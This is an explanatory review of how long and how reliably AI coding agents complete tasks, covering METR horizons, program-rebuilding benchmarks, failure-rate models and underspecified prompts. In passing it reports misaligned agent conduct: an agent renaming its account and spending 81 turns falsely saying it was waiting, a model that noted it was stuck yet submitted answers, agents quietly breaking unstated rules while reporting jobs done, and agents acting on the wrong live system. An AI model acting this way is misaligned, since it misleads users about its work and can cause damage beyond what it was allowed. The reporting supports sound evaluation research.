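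Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true between one day and one week, a model could move from a 10-hour horizon to a 40-hour one with only a small improvement in ability. They recommend that anyone who extends the method to longer tasks publish plots of difficulty against human completion time alongside the horizons.

METR has also begun to rely on individual tasks when it judges the strongest models. In September 2026, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is named after a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it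 unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also gave the models tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

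The evaluation-design results have still improved. In METR's grading, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". It isn't obvious how this fits with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass but still not one a researcher would choose to run. It would also help to know how often METR's researchers find a colleague's first proposal useful, because the finding is less damning if they reject most of those too.

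METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't fit a trend to them as it does for coding. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get when a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. An agent working from one prompt has a similar problem while it runs, because it can fix code that fails a test but gets no signal that an evaluation it designed is dull. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than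 on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

Week-long horizons therefore apply only to work such as rewriting a data pipeline to match an exact specification, which is close to what METR measures. No comparable horizon exists for a week spent deciding which features to drop from a product.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode tests how large a software project an AI can complete alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, developed it with METR. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, including some that the agent never sees. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to software for bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression.

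When the task is to reproduce an existing program, the original's behavior defines nearly everything the result should do, including details such as how to handle an empty file. Evaluators can therefore set very large tasks and still score them automatically. Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI help.

MirrorCode also lets agents spend far more money. Many coding benchmarks cap spending on the model at $1 to $10 per task, which ends most runs within minutes or hours. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A low cap can make a model look unable to do a task when it has only run out of budget.

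Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, when the results came out in June 2026. Every model failed on the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) reported that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. It also reported that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR believe would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

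At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work. Even 80 hours is well above the longest horizon METR had published by then, which was at least 16 hours, for Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible because a 50% horizon requires success about half the time, and this was one success that people picked out because it was impressive. Copying a program also gives the agent an unusually exact target, and much of the work may be features that it can add and test one at a time, which METR would not count as one long task.

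Because the target programs already exist, a model may have been trained on some of their source code. Epoch AI's leaderboard makes simply copying that code harder by requiring the agent to write each program in two languages, generally Go and Ada. A model that had memorized a program in another language would still have to translate it, although its memory of the design would help. The leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, which makes 30 tasks, and Epoch AI runs each task three times.

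A similar benchmark, *ProgramBench*, gave a very different result. The agent gets a compiled program, which it can run but can't easily read, and its documentation, and must write a complete codebase that behaves the same way. On the May 2026 leaderboard, the best model, GPT-5.5, fully rebuilt one of the 200 programs (0.5%). It came close on another 27 (13.5%), passing at least 95% of the tests for each.

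The 56% and 0.5% scores differ so much that neither alone is a good measure of what models can do with "whole programs". The two benchmarks use different target programs and tests, and their top scores belong to different models, so the gap has no single cause. ProgramBench's scores are low partly because a program must pass every test. If passing 95% of the tests were enough, the best model would score about 14%. Which threshold is fairer depends on how the program will be used. A compression program that corrupts one file in twenty is worthless, but a developer could probably finish a nearly complete command-line tool in an afternoon.

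### Many changes to the same project

Most programmers usually change an existing program rather than write a whole new one, and each change builds on the last. Two 2026 benchmarks test agents on this kind of work by comparing an agent that starts each step from clean, correct code with one that must continue from its own earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

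SWE-Milestone has 98 human-checked milestones, or substantial steps in a project's development, from seven software projects in five programming languages. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from a correct copy of the project. When they had to work through the milestones in sequence on one continuously changing codebase, the best score was 38%. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

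ChainSWE is a similar test with smaller steps. It arranges 304 reported bugs from 54 projects in 100 chains of about three each. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. In 318 of the 663 failures after the first step of a chain, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code.

| Benchmark | Each step from correct code | Continuing from its own work |
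|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | about 80% or more | 38% (best score) |
| ChainSWE | 58.9% | 36.5% |

The second column is closer to how an agent performs when it works alone for a long time. The first is closer to having a programmer review and repair each change before asking for the next, although real reviewers miss faults and these benchmarks supply code known to be correct. High scores on separate bug fixes are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a week of connected changes.

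### An eleven-day proof

The largest projects AI has completed involve teams of agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer-checked proof must spell out every step in a formal language so that a program can verify it. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

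The 11 days are agent runtime, which comes to hundreds of days of machine work across dozens of agents. The project shows that agents can produce a very large body of correct, connected work with very little human labor for its size. It is much weaker evidence of what one agent will do with one prompt. A researcher directed the team, so the proof does not count as one-prompt completion, however rarely the researcher intervened.

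The agents also had two advantages that are rare in ordinary programming. Mathematicians had already proved the result and published the argument, so the agents could follow it. And the proof checker accepted or rejected every step the agents wrote, so one agent could build on another's work without rechecking it.

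## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), expressed this idea as a one-line formula. The formula fit models from early 2025 fairly well but fits recent ones poorly, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Separate experiments suggest that agents also do worse when they have to build on their own earlier mistakes.

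### A constant failure rate

Suppose an agent is equally likely to ruin a task in every minute of it, counting the minutes a skilled person would need rather than the minutes the agent runs. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's work right. Its chance of success decays as a radioactive substance does, and its 50% horizon is the half-life:

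p = 2^(−t/T)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length and T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the task length squares the chance of success. Dividing the task into steps differently does not change p, because six ten-minute steps carry the same total risk as one hour-long step.

The formula's only adjustable number is T, the 50% horizon, so T determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = −T × log2(0.8), or about 0.32T. Setting it to 0.99 gives 0.0145T, or about T/69. A model with a 10-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of just under 9 minutes.

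Ord drew this curve over METR's early results and judged that it fit about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, which has two adjustable numbers, but did not compare them formally. The formula also explained why METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% horizons (212 days) and 80% horizons (213 days), because halving a constant failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

### The formula against published horizons

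METR's published figures for five models give these ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (formula predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

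Every ratio is below the prediction, and the gap is much wider for the later models. Ord considered 0.25 close enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the measured one. METR's first estimates for that model, which it corrected in March 2026, gave a lower ratio of 0.07. The estimates for the other four models predate the correction, so their ratios are probably a little too low.

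Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A lower constant failure rate can't explain the longer 50% horizon, because it would have lengthened the 80% horizon too. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's announcement, which attributed the gap between the two horizons to the model's success on longer tasks in particular.

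Measurement errors explain part of the misfit. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes raised the ratio to roughly a quarter. Noise in the task lengths also lowers the ratio. A task's listed length may be four times too long or too short, which makes success seem to depend less on length than it does. METR's rough correction for this noise gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Neither change alone brings the ratio up to 0.32.

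### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Ord noted in his original essay that a mismatch could also arise because some kinds of work carry more risk per hour than others, and averaging over them flattens the curve.

Suppose a model has a half-life of 100 hours on the familiar half of the tasks in a suite and 2.5 hours on the unfamiliar half. On ten-hour tasks, it succeeds at 93% of the familiar ones and 6% of the unfamiliar ones, so its overall 50% horizon is ten hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 46 minutes, or 0.18 times as long, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. It would also succeed at 44% of 20-hour tasks, while a single half-life of ten hours would predict 25%.

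GPT-5's results in METR's tests look much like this. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved about a third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

Because of this pattern, retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. Suppose each attempt at a task in the mixed third has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt at a random task then succeeds half the time. If it fails, there is a two-in-three chance that the model never solves that task, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. One retry therefore raises the total success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% for independent attempts. Six attempts in total raise it to 66%, compared with 98%.

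So a developer whose agent has failed should usually change something, such as the prompt, before trying again. A different model may also help. An AI's general ability and a task's general difficulty don't fully predict how that AI will do on that task, so Nguyen and Fithian allow for repeated attempts to have similar outcomes even after accounting for both. One model may therefore be able to complete a task that another of about the same overall ability fails every time.

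### Other curves, other explanations

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the constant-rate formula when k is 1. A k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k significantly below 1, and most were around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15T, much closer to the ratios for recent models.

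A mix of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate fall as attempts go on, because the attempts that last longest are mostly at easy tasks. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the task and rarely goes wrong later.

The choice of formula matters most at high success rates. For a model with a 10-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is almost nine minutes with a constant failure rate but about half a minute when k is 0.6. Ord noted that the flexible formula and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 20.

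*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a contest between the model and the task, scored like a game between two rated chess players, and doesn't divide the task into steps. In the simplest version, the odds of success equal the model's 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post argues that this account explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. The good fit of a constant failure rate is therefore weak evidence that agents fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate.

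Nguyen and Fithian found that the success rate stays nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which is harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, a model that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only 21% of 30-minute tasks (0.9 to the power of 15), a far steeper fall than their curve implies.

### More steps, or harder steps?

Errors compound when every step has to be right and the agent can't repair its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail more than half of all tasks with 69 steps or more. At 99.9%, it could handle tasks with ten times as many steps at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a seemingly trivial gain in single-step accuracy can therefore greatly extend the length of tasks a model can finish. This is consistent with what Kwa and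 colleagues observed in March 2025, that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

Long tasks can also contain harder steps, or become harder as earlier work accumulates. In July 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a way to separate these effects from compounding. An evaluator divides a long task into checkable stages and runs the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point, with the earlier stages already complete. The evaluator then multiplies the stage success rates to predict success on the whole task, and compares that prediction with the agent's actual success rate when it works straight through. The agent, its tools and its instructions must be the same in both cases.

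The paper's example is a job with four repairs. An agent that succeeds at each repair 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8 to the power of 4), so a 41% success rate on the full job would need no special explanation. If the agent completes the job only 10% of the time, something about the long run is making the later repairs harder. The paper measures this gap as the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the actual rate, here log(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, and calls it the horizon residual. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better on the full job than expected from its success rate on separate repairs, perhaps because it gets feedback or recovers from errors.

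The method needs a lot of data. With 250 runs on a single task, 50 at each of the four repairs and 50 at the full job, the paper's approximate formula gives a 95% interval for the example of about 0.5 to 2.3. This means the agent does between 1.7 and 10 times worse than predicted. The interval would be even wider for a job the agent almost never completes. The prepared starting points can also introduce errors, because a correct solution to one stage may not work with the starting point someone built for the next.

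The paper is a proposal and relies on other people's experiments. The closest is ChainSWE, the test with chains of bugs. Agents' own earlier code clearly matters there, since they fixed more of the same bugs when they started from correct code. But slightly more than half of the failures after the first bug in a chain were on bugs the agent had also failed to fix from correct code, so at most about half of these failures came from the agent's earlier work. The share may be lower, because agents don't always get the same result twice and some of the remaining failures may be due to luck.

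The larger fall in SWE-Milestone is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues warn that the separate scores would first have to be combined along the project's chain of dependencies, so ordinary compounding may explain some of the fall.

### Misled by earlier mistakes

An early mistake can cause later ones by leaving broken code behind. The record of the mistake may also lead to more errors, because a language model chooses each action by continuing the text so far, and it may continue text full of errors with more errors.

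Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, using a task in which the model tracked a changing value over many turns. They held the turn and the format of the history fixed, and varied only how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models were more accurate when fewer of those answers were wrong. Since the length was the same, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes can cause further ones. However, the task was much simpler than software work. They also found that the effect largely disappeared in models that reason before they answer, and most current coding agents use such models. The harm from inherited code in ChainSWE would remain, since careful reasoning doesn't restore a file that the agent has already broken.

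Agents may also fail on longer tasks because they lose information from earlier in the run. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run may produce far more. The harness then has to summarize or discard older material. If the summary leaves out a decision made in the second hour, the agent may contradict it in the tenth.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that a long task doesn't necessarily need a large context window. A harness can complete a long task with a small window by summarizing aggressively, at some risk to correctness, while a system with a huge window may retain nothing between sessions. The survey also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so at least part of the limit on task length lies outside the model.

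Length can also hurt performance even when everything fits in the model's context window, a problem often called context rot. But the content of the context may matter more than its length. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which models played repeated games and could cooperate or betray each other. Replacing the visible history with made-up records of cooperation, while keeping the prompt the same length, restored much of the models' cooperation. These games are quite different from programming, and the case for forgetting as a major cause of coding failures is weaker than the case for inherited mistakes.

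### Where the errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find where each first went wrong. It also describes a run outside this sample, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

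In the 95 runs, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Most errors were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. The study cites a separate analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error also usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

If errors struck at a constant rate, the first error would come later. On a task with a 50% success rate, the median first error in failed runs would come 41% of the way through. The median would be 18% only if the agents almost never completed the task. Early decisions may be riskier because they include how to interpret the instruction and which approach to take. But runs that go wrong may also last longer, as the one with Alex Turner did, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the total.

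The agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 72% of the failed runs, there was evidence of the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

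These numbers overstate how badly agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. If an agent noticed a mistake and repaired it, the run probably succeeded and was left out of the study. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, and many of these were only about ten steps long. Claude, rather than a person, marked where each error began. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the first error before the step they had called decisive. Both labels could be right, because the decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run, and it can come after the first error.

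Some failures had little to do with the model's ability. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source data, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

Other evidence also suggests that models are weak at recovering from mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves without outside information, such as a test result. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put their success at 12 hours at about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. However, the data mixed people of different abilities, which would flatten their curve even if they were no better at this.

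### Training on short tasks

Companies can make, run and score short practice tasks more cheaply than long ones, so models have probably had far more practice at short tasks. Models also learn less from each attempt at a long task. If an agent gets only a pass or fail after hundreds of steps, it is hard to tell which step was wrong. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the research they surveyed, and describe methods that reward or grade individual steps.

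Training mainly on short tasks is a plausible reason for several of the other weaknesses. A model that rarely had to recover from its own mistakes in training may never have learned to. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models with the same computing budget, one on short tasks and one on long tasks, and compare them at both lengths. Without that comparison, this explanation has much less support than the effect of inherited mistakes.

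### What has changed in newer models

Newer models make fewer fatal errors, but up to Opus 4.5 the shape of the decline, described by k, had hardly changed. In the analysis that Ord reported, k stayed around 0.6 over several years of model improvement, and nearly all the progress came from a lower failure rate at every length. Ord had expected a lower k for Opus 4.5 because its 50% horizon was strong and its 80% horizon was ordinary, but the estimate was similar to that of other models. Ord suspected noise in the data.

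The 2026 coding benchmarks show that agents' own earlier changes still hurt their later work. It is less clear whether the strongest models of late 2026 are still misled by errors in their history or still ignore evidence against their plans, because the experiments on those two causes mostly used older systems.

For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and a model both had a 50% horizon of 10 hours, then by the formula, the person would have a 28% chance of finishing a 50-hour task and the model 16%. On a one-hour task, the model would have an 84% chance and the person 74%.

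## What prompts leave out and what human guidance adds

Agents do much worse when a prompt leaves out something they need, and they usually guess instead of asking. In tests with a simulated user who could answer questions, agents that asked recovered much of the lost performance. Splitting a long task into pieces also helps, if someone checks each piece before the agent builds on it. But even with complete instructions, the best model failed 41% of the time in an October 2026 test of features with several stages.

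### A short request with a dozen open decisions

The developer at the small invoicing company might write "add a button that downloads the invoices as a spreadsheet". This doesn't specify whether the file should contain every invoice or only those on the screen, or whether to include drafts and cancelled invoices. It also leaves open the file type, the columns and their order, whether tax gets its own column, and how to write dates and amounts. Someone must decide who may use the button, which time zone determines whether an invoice falls in June or July, and what happens if a customer has 50,000 invoices.

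Many of these decisions are harmless. Any common file type would probably do, and the agent can copy the date format from existing code. The difficult ones have answers that exist only in people's heads, such as the rule about cancelled invoices. As an invented example, suppose the agent guesses each of these correctly 85% of the time. It would get all of them right 44% of the time if there were five, and 20% of the time if there were ten. Longer tasks usually suffer more from short prompts because the number of open decisions tends to grow with the amount of work, and people don't usually write proportionally longer prompts.

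*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing more information from the instructions for office and data tasks. With the full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete every task in at least one of three attempts. It completed 60.5% of the tasks with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two missing.

A long task can leave few decisions open, as the rebuilt programs in MirrorCode show. Ordinary work usually leaves more open, and METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

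Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the work starts. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in which a user asks for a feature and then adds requirements in stages. In one task, the user of a drawing program first gets a menu for creating connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. Of 147 groups of later requirements, 85 depended on something the user had not yet said or on a discovery made during the work. The earlier messages specified the exact behavior well enough for an agent to safely build it in advance for only 16 groups, so even a very perceptive agent would have had to wait for most of the others.

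### Guessing, asking and full instructions

Researchers measure the effect of missing detail by removing information from tasks with good instructions and comparing the results. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults and requests from Python projects. A language model shortened each report, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full report. In the last case, the prompt required the agent to ask questions.

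Asking questions helped every model, raising success by as much as 74% over guessing. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a shortened report and could ask questions, it solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, was 54%. The shortened reports were vaguer than most vague reports that real users write, so the experiment probably overstates how much guessing usually hurts. It may also overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated user knew which files needed changes and would name them if asked.

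Pu and colleagues found smaller losses on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Full instructions | Detail removed | Detail removed, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
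| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that often asked questions, and the only one that fully recovered from the missing details. It did slightly better than with full instructions, but the two results aren't perfectly comparable because some tasks appear more than once among the stripped versions. The losses were modest partly because 35 of the 100 stripped versions lacked only details that agents could reliably work out.

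*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each task and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Four leading models solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks in three attempts when given all the information, but between 1% and 9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

Much of the collapse occurred because agents had to resolve every gap to pass, and the models' questions resolved only 24 to 36% of them. At 36%, an agent would resolve all four gaps in a typical task less than 2% of the time, assuming each gap is resolved independently. At 90%, it would still do so only 66% of the time. The researchers also discarded any task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking, so the result is good evidence that models ask poorly, but little evidence of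 how often an ordinary prompt has a gap that causes failure.

### A broken rule can look like success

The kind of information that is missing also matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four different harnesses. They made the goal, the context or the rules of each task either unclear or absent, and recorded separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it broke any rules:

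| Instructions | Job finished | Job finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules unclear | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is not very surprising, because the agents couldn't know about a rule that nobody had stated, and the researchers had supplied tools that made the rule easy to break. But the agents finished as many jobs as they did with complete instructions, so nothing would have alerted the user to the problem. The spreadsheet with cancelled invoices is a failure of this type. When a prompt leaves out a goal instead, the work tends to be visibly incomplete.

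Asking questions was also least likely to help agents when the rules were missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with complete instructions. On that assumption, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Each run was limited to five minutes, so these percentages may not carry over to work that takes hours.

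A wrong guess on a live computer system can do damage that is hard to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examined agents such as Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of system administration tasks based on real incidents. When the instruction was unclear about which system it referred to, agents often acted on the wrong one. Hints about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

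### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Current coding agents can ask the user questions. Claude Code, for example, gives the model a tool for this. To use it well, the model must detect that the prompt leaves something out and determine that it can't fill the gap itself.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask for missing information by giving them either a full or a shortened report and telling them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt said that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18%, and it asked needlessly about 3% of the full reports. The stronger prompt did not help Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked under any of the prompts, even though it solved problems with full reports about as well as Sonnet 4.

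A sentence in the prompt can also make a model ask fewer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive. The benefit of being able to ask fell by about a third. The harness also affects how often models ask. With one of the four harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested, models asked questions in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with between 8% and 11% for the other three.

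A model that notices missing information may still not ask for it. Trinh and colleagues found many runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. OpenAI's models more often proceeded confidently on a false belief.

Many gaps in a request only become visible during the work, so an agent can't ask all its questions before it starts. On database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. Approving a plan before the agent has looked at the project can therefore leave gaps unnoticed. Contradictions were easier to find in advance because they were often visible in the request. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from about six, because it read the code first and asked only what it couldn't find there.

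### When the missing information arrives

Supplying missing information helps less if the agent has already built on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked. On a set of tool-use tasks with the goal missing, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% if they learned it at 30%, and to 39% at 70%, which was no better than never learning it (40%). Most of these runs took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% point was the first or second action.

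In the coding tasks, learning a rule late did less harm than learning the goal late. Agents succeeded 81% of the time if they learned the rule early, 68% if they learned it 90% of the way through, and 56% if they never did. A programmer can often add a check or filter to finished code, but work toward the wrong goal may be useless. The samples were small, with 12 to 31 combinations of model and task behind each coding figure. Still, the results suggest that a developer who remembers the cancelled invoices halfway through a run should tell the agent right away. If the agent is building the wrong feature, the developer should probably stop it and start again.

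On their own, models tended to ask clarifying questions late. In a separate set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked them in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Older research had suggested that giving instructions piece by piece in itself lowers performance. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 chat models. They split complete instructions into fragments and revealed at most one per message. Performance fell by an average of 39%. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. When a model received all the fragments together as a list, it did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording did not explain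 the drop. The models answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers.

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result in October 2026. On FeatureLoop, 12 models completed an average of 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. All 12 models did better with staged requirements.

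The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Laban and Hayashi's models were older and had no tools, and each fragment could overturn an answer the model had already given. In FeatureLoop, each message generally asked for another piece of working software, and the agent had a new session to build and test it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against treating the 39% as an estimate for coding agents, which can run code and revise files. Together, the results suggest that adding requirements in stages is fine, but that it is risky to let an agent start on a fragment whose meaning depends on information it doesn't have yet.

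When a long discussion has changed the requirements several times, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises rewriting the settled decisions as one specification and starting from that. Laban and Hayashi's data support this. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the instructions one fragment at a time. Repeating all the fragments in a final message raised the score to 77%. Giving it the same list in a new conversation, without its earlier wrong answers, raised the score to 91%.

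### The cost of a full specification

Writing everything down takes time, and direct measurements of that time are hard to find. In the invoice example, the developer needed 30 minutes if one prompt succeeded and 150 if it failed, so each extra percentage point of success saves an average of 1.2 minutes. Spending another 20 minutes on the prompt saves time overall only if it raises the chance of success by at least 17 points. If the agent instead asked four questions that took two minutes each to answer, a 7-point increase would be enough.

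Pu and colleagues point out that an agent's questions interrupt the user and leave the agent waiting, and that users lose trust in an agent that asks too much. In their tests, reviewers using a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything.

Each percentage point added to the chance of success saves more time on larger tasks. If a feature takes its maintainer ten hours by hand, preventing a complete failure saves ten hours, so each point saves six minutes on average. But larger tasks also need longer specifications, and in the extreme case, describing every detail takes about as much work as writing the program. Someone who doesn't yet know what they want can't write such a description at all. The developer can avoid repeating some of this work by putting lasting rules, such as the one about cancelled invoices, in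 the project's file of standing instructions, so that they apply to every later task.

Huang and colleagues recommend starting a prompt with what the agent may do and which data it may use, because agents rarely ask about rules. The required result comes next, followed by the files and other inputs the agent needs. Vague wording may be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file was meant, whereas deleting the reference sometimes led them to notice the gap and ask.

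### Splitting a task helps only if someone checks the pieces

Instead of writing a longer prompt, a developer can split the job and give the agent one piece at a time, but splitting alone doesn't improve the odds of completing the whole job if the agent's failure rate is constant. Suppose such an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, so its chance of success halves with every 4 hours of task length. It completes an 8-hour task 25% of the time. It completes a 2-hour piece 71% of the time, but all four pieces have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.71 to the power of 4, which is also 25%.

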